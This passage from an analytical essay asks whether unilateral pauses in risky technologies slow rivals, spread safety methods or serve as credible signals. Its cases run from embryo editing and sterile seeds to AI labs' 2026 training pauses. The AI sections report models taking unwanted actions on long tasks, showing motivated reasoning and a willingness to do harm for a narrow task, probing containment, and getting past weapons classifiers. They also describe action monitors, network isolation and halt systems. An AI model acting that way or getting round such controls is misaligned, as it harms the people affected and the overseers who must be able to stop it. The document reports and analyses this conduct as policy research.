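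| Manhattan Genomics | August 2025 | Not public | Prevent inherited disease; closed within months |
| Preventive | October 2025 | Almost $30 million | Find out whether embryo editing can be made safe, then correct serious genetic conditions |
| Origin Genomics | March 2026 | Not public | Research in the US on correcting severe inherited diseases |

Bootstrap Bio was founded around the end of 2023, since it was about 18 months old when Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025) appeared. An extract from that report, posted on the Genetic Literacy Project website, mentions a plan for human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. The trials may not involve embryos, because a co-founder has spoken of testing gene editing on adults there.

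Preventive has the most money. Piquard (2026) reported in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* that its backers include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman. A Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED that Preventive's executives had privately mentioned a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington, the founder, called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term before it had done enough preclinical research. The Journal also reported that Preventive was considering work outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

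Manhattan Genomics stopped work at the end of 2025 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, founded Origin Genomics less than three months later, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* from the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing. In its launch announcement, Origin Genomics promised to work only in the United States and only on research, though it hopes to offer a related treatment for mitochondrial disease if the law changes.

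Very few couples need embryo editing to have a healthy, genetically related child. Most people at risk of passing on a disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Editing is the only option when every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance when both parents have sickle cell disease. According to Undark, a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that there are fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. Even at $1 million each, a dozen births would bring in $12 million a year, less than half of what Preventive has already raised.

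Investors who expect a profit must therefore be counting on wider use. In *Why some researchers are editing human genes in embryos* (Hernandez, 2026), science journalist Ashley Smart said that the number of candidates could reach hundreds or thousands if it included couples with only some affected embryos. Enhancement could be a much larger market. Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference that editing embryos to prevent disease had no real benefit, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. But intelligence depends on many genes, as well as upbringing and surroundings, and experts doubt that editing could raise it much.

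### Why companies stayed out of embryo editing for so long

The published calls for restraint probably explain only a small part of the nine-year wait. The companies that made or supported these calls would most likely have stayed out anyway, because they had patient treatments to protect and little to gain from a tiny market that might embarrass them.

The law was a stronger barrier. For about a decade, a rider in Congress's annual spending legislation has barred the FDA from considering studies that would use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Many other countries forbid such pregnancies, though some have no stated policy. The rider does not prohibit privately funded laboratory research, which is the only work Origin Genomics says it is doing.

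The tools also weren't good enough. The original form of CRISPR, the most widely used editing method, cuts both strands of DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. In one 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. Base editing and prime editing change DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that base editing in embryos had avoided the widespread chromosome damage seen with the older method. But stray edits and mosaicism remained, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*. Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells genetic screening of embryos, plans to pay for the next stage of that research.

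General public opposition is a weaker explanation. In a 2026 poll in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy, more people supported than opposed editing embryos, even to prevent a manageable condition such as asthma. The question did not mention risks, so the support may be shallow. In an older Pew Research Center survey, majorities in 20 countries favoured gene editing to treat a baby's serious disease. But in 16 of those countries, a majority also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

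The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard has restrained companies as well as itself. Scientists there developed base and prime editing, and the institute's written licences forbid any use on the human germ line. A start-up that wants to sell edited embryos in a country where the institute holds patents would need to negotiate different licence terms, use another method or risk a lawsuit. One of prime editing's inventors advises Preventive, so the company presumably knows this. The restriction is limited, because universities and other non-profit bodies need no written licence for internal research.

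The 2025 call for a moratorium has not stopped anyone so far. Preventive announced its funding five months later. The three organisations repeated their position that November (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025), and Smith and Hunt (2026) argued the case again in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. People disagree about how soon the start-ups could act on their plans. Berry suggested 12 to 24 months with good funding. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, thought in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The three organisations expect the necessary safety research alone to take much more than a decade.

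### Monsanto's sterile seeds

Farmers in many countries keep part of each harvest to plant the next year, which costs seed companies repeat sales. In 1998 Delta & Pine Land, an American cotton-seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to prevent this. The seed carries a toxin gene that a stretch of DNA keeps switched off. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a chemical that makes the plant's cells cut out this stretch. The crop grows normally, but late in the season the toxin kills the embryos in the new seeds. The farmer can sell the harvest but can't grow anything from it. Campaigners named the method "Terminator".

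Monsanto became the main target when it bid for Delta & Pine Land in May 1998. It resisted for more than a year, and still had no intention of backing down in July 1999, according to a press account that IATP reproduces. Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds agricultural research for poor countries, urged Monsanto's board to drop the idea. On 4 October, Shapiro then promised Conway "not to commercialize sterile seed technologies" in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (1999).

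No law required Monsanto to give up the technology. Public opposition was clearly the main cause, but Monsanto also had little to lose. Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, noted that the technology's commercial potential was uncertain and that the controversy was hurting Monsanto's share price and might put off foreign companies interested in a merger. The seeds were still several years from market, according to The Western Producer, a Canadian farm newspaper. Monsanto didn't own the patent, and it dropped its bid for Delta & Pine Land in December 1999.

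Monsanto's promise not to commercialize sterile seeds was narrower than it sounded. Pesticide Action Network's *Monsanto Won’t Commercialize Terminator* reported that the company would continue research on switching other crop traits on and off. In 2003 a Monsanto employee co-wrote a seed-industry paper in favour of sterile seeds, which GMWatch criticized in *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology*. By 2005 Monsanto's website limited the commitment to food crops, which would have left Monsanto free to sell sterile cotton seeds. In letters that ETC Group (2006) published, campaigners pressed the company to explain the difference. When Monsanto finally bought Delta & Pine Land in 2007, it acquired that company's share of the patent but still did not sell sterile seeds.

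No one else commercialized the method either. Delta & Pine Land had never made the promise and remained independent for years after 1999, so it was free to continue. In 2000 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against approving even field trials until more evidence was available, and India and Brazil later passed bans. But the United States never joined the convention and had no such ban, so any American seed company could have used the method after the patent expired in about 2015.

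Seed companies had other ways to make farmers buy again. Hybrid maize loses much of its yield if farmers replant the harvest, so most of them already buy new seed every year. For soybeans, Monsanto used contracts that forbade saving seed, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that its patents covered the offspring of the seeds it sold. Sterile seeds would have saved some of the cost of enforcing those rights but caused another public fight.

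### From Monsanto's wheat to HB4

Roundup Ready wheat was much closer to market than the sterile seeds. Its added gene let the crop survive glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup, and the company had applied for approval in the United States and Canada. On 10 May 2004, Monsanto announced that it was deferring the wheat until other genetically modified wheat traits arrived (Monsanto, 2004). The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004) gave an estimate of four to eight years for those traits, including resistance to the fungal disease fusarium.

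Carl Casale, the executive in charge, told reporters that Monsanto's decision to shelve its modified wheat was "first and foremost" about economic opportunity (Rainford). Farmers had cut North American spring wheat planting by nearly a quarter since 1997. Pollack (2004), in *Monsanto shelves plans for modified wheat*, emphasised farmers' fear of losing billions of dollars in exports. The Canadian Wheat Board (2004), the farmers' marketing body, said that its members overwhelmingly opposed the crop because it threatened their premium markets.

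These explanations are largely the same. Foreign millers and shoppers did not want modified wheat, so farmers did not want to grow it, and Monsanto would have had few customers. Modified maize and soybeans had avoided this problem because much of the harvest feeds animals. Regulators had not blocked the wheat; the FDA's safety consultation was still open when Monsanto wrote to the agency on 9 June to report the deferral.

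The next developer was Bioceres, an Argentine company that farmers founded in 2001. Its HB4 wheat carries a sunflower gene meant to limit losses in drought and also tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate. Argentina approved it in October 2020, 16 years and five months after Monsanto's announcement, but made commercial sale depend on approval from Brazil, the biggest buyer of Argentine wheat. Brazil agreed to import the flour in November 2021, and Argentina permitted full commercial sale in May 2022, 18 years after Monsanto stopped. Growers under contract to Bioceres had already planted more than 50,000 hectares in 2021, under 1% of Argentina's wheat area. The United States cleared HB4 for cultivation in August 2024.

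Monsanto's withdrawal probably did little to bring Bioceres in. Argentine public researchers were studying the sunflower gene before 2004, and Bioceres's wheat addressed a different problem. Nobody took over Roundup Ready wheat itself. Bioceres could offer farmers protection in dry years, and Argentina's condition meant they would not grow the wheat at scale until their main customer accepted it. North American farmers in 2004 sold to dozens of countries and had no comparable assurance.

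### What attracts a new developer

| | Heritable gene editing | Sterile seeds | Modified wheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Cheap per embryo, but years of safety research | Moderate, with a patent until about 2015 | High: long breeding, field trials and approval in several countries |
| Expected profit | Very small for strict medical need; possibly large for enhancement | Small, because hybrids and contracts did the same job | Small until importers accept it |
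| Legal bans | US and many other countries forbid pregnancies | None at first; later India and Brazil | None in the US, Canada or Argentina, but approval required |
| Capable developers | A few academic labs and several start-ups | A handful of large seed companies | A few large companies and Bioceres |
| Wait for a new developer | About 9 years, with no product yet | None after 27 years | 16 years to first approval |

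Legal bans do not explain well why newcomers took up some abandoned technologies and not others. Start-ups entered heritable editing even though it faced the strictest bans of the three technologies, while American seed companies ignored a technology they could have sold legally. Bans may still determine what the newcomers do next, because they make a clinic much harder to start than a research company.

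The cost of entry doesn't explain much either. Bioceres entered despite facing the most expensive approval process, while the sterile-seed patent had already set out a design for others to develop. The number of capable firms matters mainly when it is close to zero, and it wasn't in any of these cases.

Expected profit, as the newcomer sees it, fits the three cases best. Sangamo and Editas saw embryo editing as a risk to their main business. Preventive has no such business to lose, and its investors may accept a small chance of a very large return. No seed company, old or new, had a reason to see sterile seeds as a chance at such a return. Three cases can't establish a rule, and it is easy to infer expectations from the outcome. But the 2019 estimate of fewer than a dozen births and Monsanto's wheat figures both date from before anyone could check them against the results of the newcomers'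 products.

By the same test, a frontier AI lab that gave up a profitable line of work could expect rivals to replace it quickly. Customers already pay for the product, no law bans training it, and several companies have the staff and chips to do so. Waits of nine or 16 years are a better guide to AI applications that few people would buy or that would damage the seller's other business. The Broad Institute's licences suggest a way to extend restraint to rivals, but it requires owning something they need and can't easily replace. A leading lab can set similar terms for customers who use its models, but it can't impose them on a competitor that trains its own.

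## Do pauses produce safety methods that others adopt?

A lab can't force its competitors to slow down, but it may be able to help them. If it spends a pause building a better way to monitor or contain its models, and other labs adopt it, they become safer without slowing down. For this to happen, the pause has to produce a method, the method has to work, and other labs have to adopt it because of the pause.

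Each link needs its own evidence:

- A method counts as a product of the pause if the work started after the company stopped, or could not have gone ahead while training ran. If a similar company built the same thing without stopping, the pause probably wasn't necessary.
- Evidence that the method works should come from people who didn't build it, or from a real incident that nobody staged.
- Adoption takes more than resemblance to prove. Two labs that suffer similar incidents will tend to make similar repairs, so the best evidence is a statement by the adopting lab, or a detail it is unlikely to have invented by itself.

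All the steps together are much less likely to succeed than any one of them. If, for illustration, a pause has an 80% chance of yielding a safety method, the method has a 50% chance of working, and a working method has a 20% chance of spreading because of the pause, the chance of all three is 8%.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The best precedent comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, several of whom were doing such work, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

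In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could restart. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level to a degree of containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants recommended that most experiments go ahead under these conditions and that scientists continue to defer a few.

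The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. Riskier experiments needed higher levels of both. Scientists who depended on NIH grants had to comply.

The moratorium produced some new safety methods, though fewer than its reputation suggests. These were mostly biological, since laboratories that handled dangerous microbes had already used sealed rooms and cabinets for decades. After Asilomar, Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama spent about a year creating a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could not build its cell wall without a nutrient the human gut does not supply. NIH approved the strain for experiments that required a weakened host.

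The effect of the containment is harder to judge. Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA research, but there may have been little to contain, since the dangers turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group had feared. NIH began relaxing the rules within three years.

This case is strongest on adoption. The guidelines governed federally funded work across the United States, and an amended version is still in force. Other countries wrote comparable rules. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but many did.

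But this was a collective pause, and funders backed it. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed it almost everywhere, so those who waited didn't lose out to rivals who published first. Britain's Medical Research Council told the scientists it funded to comply, and the bodies that later wrote the rules also funded the research. If one university had stopped alone in 1974 and designed the same four levels, it would have had no way to get others to use them, and an AI lab that pauses alone is in the same position.

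### What OpenAI built

The clearest example of a pause leading to a safety method is one of OpenAI's least noticed pauses in 2026. Some of its staff had been using a model trained for very long tasks, and the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, used these failures to build new tests and a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

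OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because the replayed cases came from the same period of use that had shaped the safeguards and OpenAI judged the severity itself. A fairer test would use failures the designers had never seen.

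The summer training pause led to broader changes at OpenAI. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. In August, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the job. OpenAI also redesigned its network controls so that one compromised job or service should not be enough to reach the internet.

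The September incident was an unplanned test of these changes. The monitoring raised a prompt alert, but the isolation failed because of a configuration error, and the halt took hours. The incident may not be an entirely fair test of the new isolation, because OpenAI was still moving jobs to the stricter environments in August and has not said whether this job had moved.

During the second pause, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, as Campbell reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI used models to test the new barriers, and the models found several kinds of weakness. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the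 company did not claim the environments were impossible to breach.

OpenAI responded to the slow halt with Control Room, its central system for managing research jobs, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 日本時事新聞, the stop happens in the shared systems that run the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their programs. If Control Room goes down, frontier research models stop too. The 35 seconds don't include the time before someone gives the order, which may account for much of September's delay. OpenAI now pauses a job automatically in the most serious case, when a model reaches the internet.

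OpenAI built these protections because of the incidents, though the pauses probably helped it build some of them faster. The July break-in would have forced the company to improve its security even if it hadn't stopped any training. OpenAI introduced Control Room more than five weeks after training had resumed, so it evidently didn't need idle clusters to finish that work. The pauses probably mattered more for isolation, because engineers can rebuild a training environment much more easily when no important job is running in it.

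Safety cases are the method least clearly produced by the pauses. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the second pause, gives early guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already brought the idea to AI, as a way to justify deploying a system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still called the debate "nascent" in March. OpenAI extended the idea to training runs. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release. A full safety case remained a goal, so other labs had no finished example to copy.

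### Has anyone copied OpenAI?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic, Google or any other lab adopted these measures because OpenAI paused.

Anthropic comes closest to having adopted another lab's safety methods. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (2026) reports that on 31 August, 13 days after OpenAI described its new safeguards, Anthropic announced real-time monitoring, hardened isolated environments and stricter training controls. These measures look very similar to OpenAI's, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presents them as a response to the company's own incidents, which it blamed on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had made the changes over the previous month, so it had probably begun some of them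 before OpenAI published anything. Most security engineers would recommend isolation and monitoring after an intrusion anyway.

Google has published nothing that connects its training safeguards to OpenAI's pauses. This is weak evidence that Google didn't copy OpenAI's methods, because labs say little about internal security and don't want to credit competitors, so outsiders could miss some copying. Control Room had also been public for less than a month at the start of December, and a competitor would need longer than that to build something similar.

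One of Anthropic's own promises may produce clearer evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if Anthropic has strong evidence that they are more effective, and if it can match them at a similar cost. If OpenAI published good evidence for its halt system, Anthropic would have to adopt something equivalent or explain why it had not.

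Shared standards could also spread these methods. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, says it centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The companies signed during OpenAI's second pause, but the pause is unlikely to have started the process, because six companies and a government probably needed more than nine days to agree on a text.

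*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies want their own standards body, modelled on the one through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, proposes shared practices for the development stage, where the institute sees risks emerging earlier than before, but says it does not want to mandate them. OpenAI supports binding rules, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. Any of these bodies could fill the role NIH filled in 1976, except that none of them funds the labs' research.

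### Safety frameworks spread without a pause

No method from a unilateral AI pause has spread nearly as far as the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 without pausing any work. By March 2026, according to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and the idea had shaped laws in California, New York and the European Union.

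Anthropic (2026) counts this among the policy's successes and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed "within a few months". That is accurate for OpenAI, which dated its first Preparedness Framework 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), but Google DeepMind took eight months.

Governments deserve some of the credit for the spread of safety frameworks. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine recommended processes, and this included being ready to pause if safeguards were missing. OpenAI described its planned framework in an update written for that summit. Google DeepMind published its own framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to produce such frameworks.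 The research group METR had also helped develop the idea, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, not Anthropic, with it.

Other companies most likely used Anthropic's framework as a model, and the summits gave them a reason to finish their own. The frameworks have a lot in common, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the shared features. So a promise to pause under certain conditions spread through the industry before any leading lab had carried out such a pause.

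Writing a policy takes little effort, however, so a better measure of influence is whether rivals adopted expensive safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protection once a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. To meet that requirement, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are separate models that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. It activated them in May 2025.

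Good evidence shows that this method makes misuse much harder but does not rule it out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers required about 24% more computing power. In a later public challenge, four outsiders passed every level.

Rivals now use similar tools. OpenAI has weapons classifiers in place before its staff use a model outside the research environment, according to 日本時事新聞. It is less clear whether OpenAI copied Anthropic. OpenAI introduced a monitor for biological risks in April 2025, three months after Anthropic published its research but a month before Anthropic activated its own system. OpenAI's framework also called for such protection. Anthropic claims only that some companies built classifiers "in a similar vein".

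### Time, staff, deadlines and publication

| Case | What had to wait | Time to produce the method | What led others to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules | Risky experiments across a whole field | 23 months | Funders' conditions |
| OpenAI's safeguards | Training runs at one company | Weeks to nearly four months | No known adoption |
| Safety frameworks | Nothing | Not applicable | Anthropic's example, summits and later laws |
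| Weapons classifiers | Release of Anthropic's most capable models | 20 months from policy to use | Published research or rivals' own frameworks |

People seem to develop safety methods mainly because they face a binding deadline. Biologists, Anthropic's product teams and OpenAI's researchers all had valuable work that could not go ahead until a safeguard existed. For Anthropic, the prospect of a pause had this effect without the loss of weeks of training. It calls its policy an "internal forcing function", meaning a rule that makes staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launch.

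The deadline has to be clear, though. Anthropic found that it often couldn't tell whether a model close to a threshold had crossed it, because the tests weren't good enough. In those cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution, but a less careful company could have used the same uncertainty to carry on. OpenAI's restart condition in September was vaguer, since it depended on the company's own confidence. A company can also rewrite its own deadline, as Anthropic did in 2026.

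A deadline also cannot produce a method that is beyond one company's means. According to a report from the research organisation RAND, quoted by Anthropic, protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A lab that paused until it could meet that standard on its own might never restart.

Extra time helps most with evidence that takes a long time to collect. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial on whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish, and adding staff doesn't make the cells grow faster. A pause of several months would let a lab get results about its current model before training the next one, even if no other lab stopped. Two weeks in August or 11 days in September were far too short for that.

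Companies can move staff without pausing training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it slowed training. But Anthropic had been transferring engineers to security since April while its training continued. A pause mainly makes the transfer easier, because the people who would have run the training have less to do.

Publishing a safety method matters more for its adoption than for its invention, and it doesn't require a pause either. Companies could copy Anthropic's framework from a public document. Containment is harder to share, since a full description of a barrier also helps anyone who wants to get past it. That may be one reason frameworks have spread faster than the safeguards OpenAI built in 2026. Labs could exchange the details privately or through a standards body, but outsiders would then struggle to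 tell which labs had adopted which safeguards.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic argues in its policy, quoted by Williams and Freund, that a lab that falls behind loses its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". OpenAI's experience gives this some support. Its long-running model's failures appeared only when staff used it for real work, and OpenAI relied on its strongest models to find gaps in its new containment. A team with weaker models might have missed the failures and the gaps.

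Other useful work needs no frontier model. Central halt systems and network isolation are mostly ordinary engineering. People outside the labs also did much of the early work on applying safety cases to AI.

A lab that pauses training also keeps the models it already has. In the earlier example of a lab with a three-month lead that stops for six months, the rival catches up after four months, so the lab's safety researchers would work with the most capable model in existence for two-thirds of the pause. If the pause lasted a year, they would finish about six months behind. They could still test the products the rival was selling, but not its unreleased models or its training runs, where the problems behind OpenAI's September pause arose.

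## When is a pause believed as a signal?

Even if a lab's pause can't delay frontier AI development for long or get rivals to copy its safeguards, it may influence people who take it as evidence that the lab considers the danger serious. Statements are weak evidence of this, because a lab that saw no danger could say the same things. An action that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence, but only if an unworried lab would have refused to make it.

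The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973 with a model of the job market. Employers can't see which applicants are productive, but they can see how long each has studied. Productive workers produce 2 units of output and the others produce 1. Studying doesn't raise anyone's output, and an amount of education y costs productive workers y/2 and the others y. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Either kind of worker would earn 1 more by meeting the requirement. The less productive ones won't study if y* is above 1, and the productive ones will if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly.

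In Spence's model, workers differ in what studying costs them. AI labs differ mainly in how much damage they expect a pause to prevent.

### A pause in dollars

Suppose a pause costs any lab $100 million a week in lost sales and delayed research. A reputation for caution is worth $300 million, because it attracts staff and customers and may lead to lighter regulation. A worried lab also expects the pause to prevent $500 million of damage, while an unworried lab expects it to prevent none. The unworried lab would then accept losses of up to $300 million from a pause, and the worried lab up to $800 million.

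| Length of pause | Cost | Unworried lab's net gain | Worried lab's net gain | Who would pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $200 million | $100 million | $600 million | Both |
| 6 weeks | $600 million | −$300 million | $200 million | Only the worried lab |
| 9 weeks | $900 million | −$600 million | −$100 million | Neither |

Only a pause of between three and eight weeks separates the two labs. If C is the cost of the pause, R the value of the reputation and D the damage the lab expects to prevent, the condition is:

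R < C < R + D

Observers who understood this would give little credit for a two-week pause, however sincere the lab was.

A pause can fail as a signal if the lab had to stop anyway. Suppose a break-in forces a lab to take its systems offline for four weeks, whatever it believes about AI. If it stays closed for six weeks, only the last two are voluntary. Those two weeks cost it $200 million, which an unworried lab would also pay. To convince anyone, the lab would have to stay closed for more than seven weeks.

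A chip shortage has a similar effect, since selling the unused capacity to waiting customers might cut the cost of the pause to $40 million a week. Six weeks would then cost $240 million, again less than the unworried lab would pay.

Suppose observers think there is a 50% chance that a lab is worried, and they expect every worried lab to stop after an incident. If they expect 80% of unworried labs to stop too, seeing the lab stop should raise their estimate only to 56%. If they expect 10% of unworried labs to stop, it should rise to 91%.

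OpenAI's first halt after the July break-in is close to the 80% case. Its later decision to keep holding back its largest reinforcement learning run is better evidence, and Anthropic's November delay, which followed no incident, is better still. But even a convincing pause shows only that the lab wanted to avoid some large loss. It may have feared lawsuits or the theft of its weights more than harm to the public.

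### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

The best-known application of this theory to an AI company is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. It divides costly signals into four kinds, according to when the sender pays:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
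- Sunk costs are paid at the start, whatever happens later. Leaving chips idle for a week is an example.
- Installment costs continue into the future, as when a company agrees to regular inspections.
- Reducible costs are also paid at the start, but the sender can earn them back. A lab that makes up lost research after a pause recovers part of its cost in this way.

Imbrie and colleagues counted Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 as an installment cost, because the company gave up more possible revenue the longer it waited. They thought this made its commitment to safety more credible. They considered the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a long account of the model's risks, a weaker signal because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. Helen Toner, one of Imbrie's colleagues on the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's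 chief executive, objected to the comparison, and the dispute added to tensions before the board briefly removed him in November 2023.

Anthropic's delay was a weaker signal than this suggests. Few outsiders knew about it until March 2023, when Anthropic described it publicly and launched Claude, so it could not have influenced most rivals in 2022. The strength of the signal also depends on the loss Anthropic expected when it decided to wait, not on the later estimate that the delay cost it billions of dollars. In the summer of 2022, hardly anyone expected a chatbot to reach 100 million users.

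A pause is also limited evidence of how a lab will act later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem for governments, namely how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state that would abuse such power might behave well until it had that power, because the eventual gain would far exceed what it lost by waiting. Its leaders or their aims might also change. Both problems apply to companies. If being first to automate AI research were worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even a lab that wasn't worried about the risks might spend $600 million on a reputation for caution and abandon it later.

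### From the employees' letter to Amodei's November plan

Public calls for a slowdown came before, between and after the pauses of 2026. The table lists what people said separately from what they gave up.

| Date (2026) | Event | Cost to those involved |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI company employees ask the US government for ways to pace AI | Very little for most signers |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its two-week training pause | Some training time, partly lost to the break-in anyway |
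| Early September | Anthropic discloses a pause of several weeks | Some training time, after incidents |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and three rival leaders agree | Very little, apart from Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators |
| 13–14 September | President Trump rejects the idea | None |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI's second training pause | Eleven days of most frontier work, after an incident |
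| 30 November | Amodei proposes legislation and reveals Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks' delay to one training run, and staff moved to other work |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development. It did not ask the signers' own employers to stop, and said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. The number of signatures rose from 1,134 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to 1,171. Employees took little risk by signing, because so many colleagues and some of their own bosses signed too.

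Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab formerly called xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed at 7 p.m. Musk's support was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry appeals.

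None of the three endorsements required much sacrifice. A rule that slows every company equally needn't weaken any company's position against its rivals, so even an unworried chief executive could support one. Public agreement can still be useful if each company would slow down but doubts that the others would. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows that everyone else has recognised the problem. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

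Altman gave up something more substantial that weekend when he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This could be expensive for a company that needs capital, but less so if OpenAI expected a poor price for its shares.

The one new commitment in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like that of employees. This could be a better signal than its price suggests. Worried and unworried labs both lose sales during a pause, but regular inspection is a much greater burden on a lab that plans to break its promises. Inspection also reduces what *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls "fakeability", which is how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. Evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm that it had delayed a training run. They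 had started work there by the time of Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

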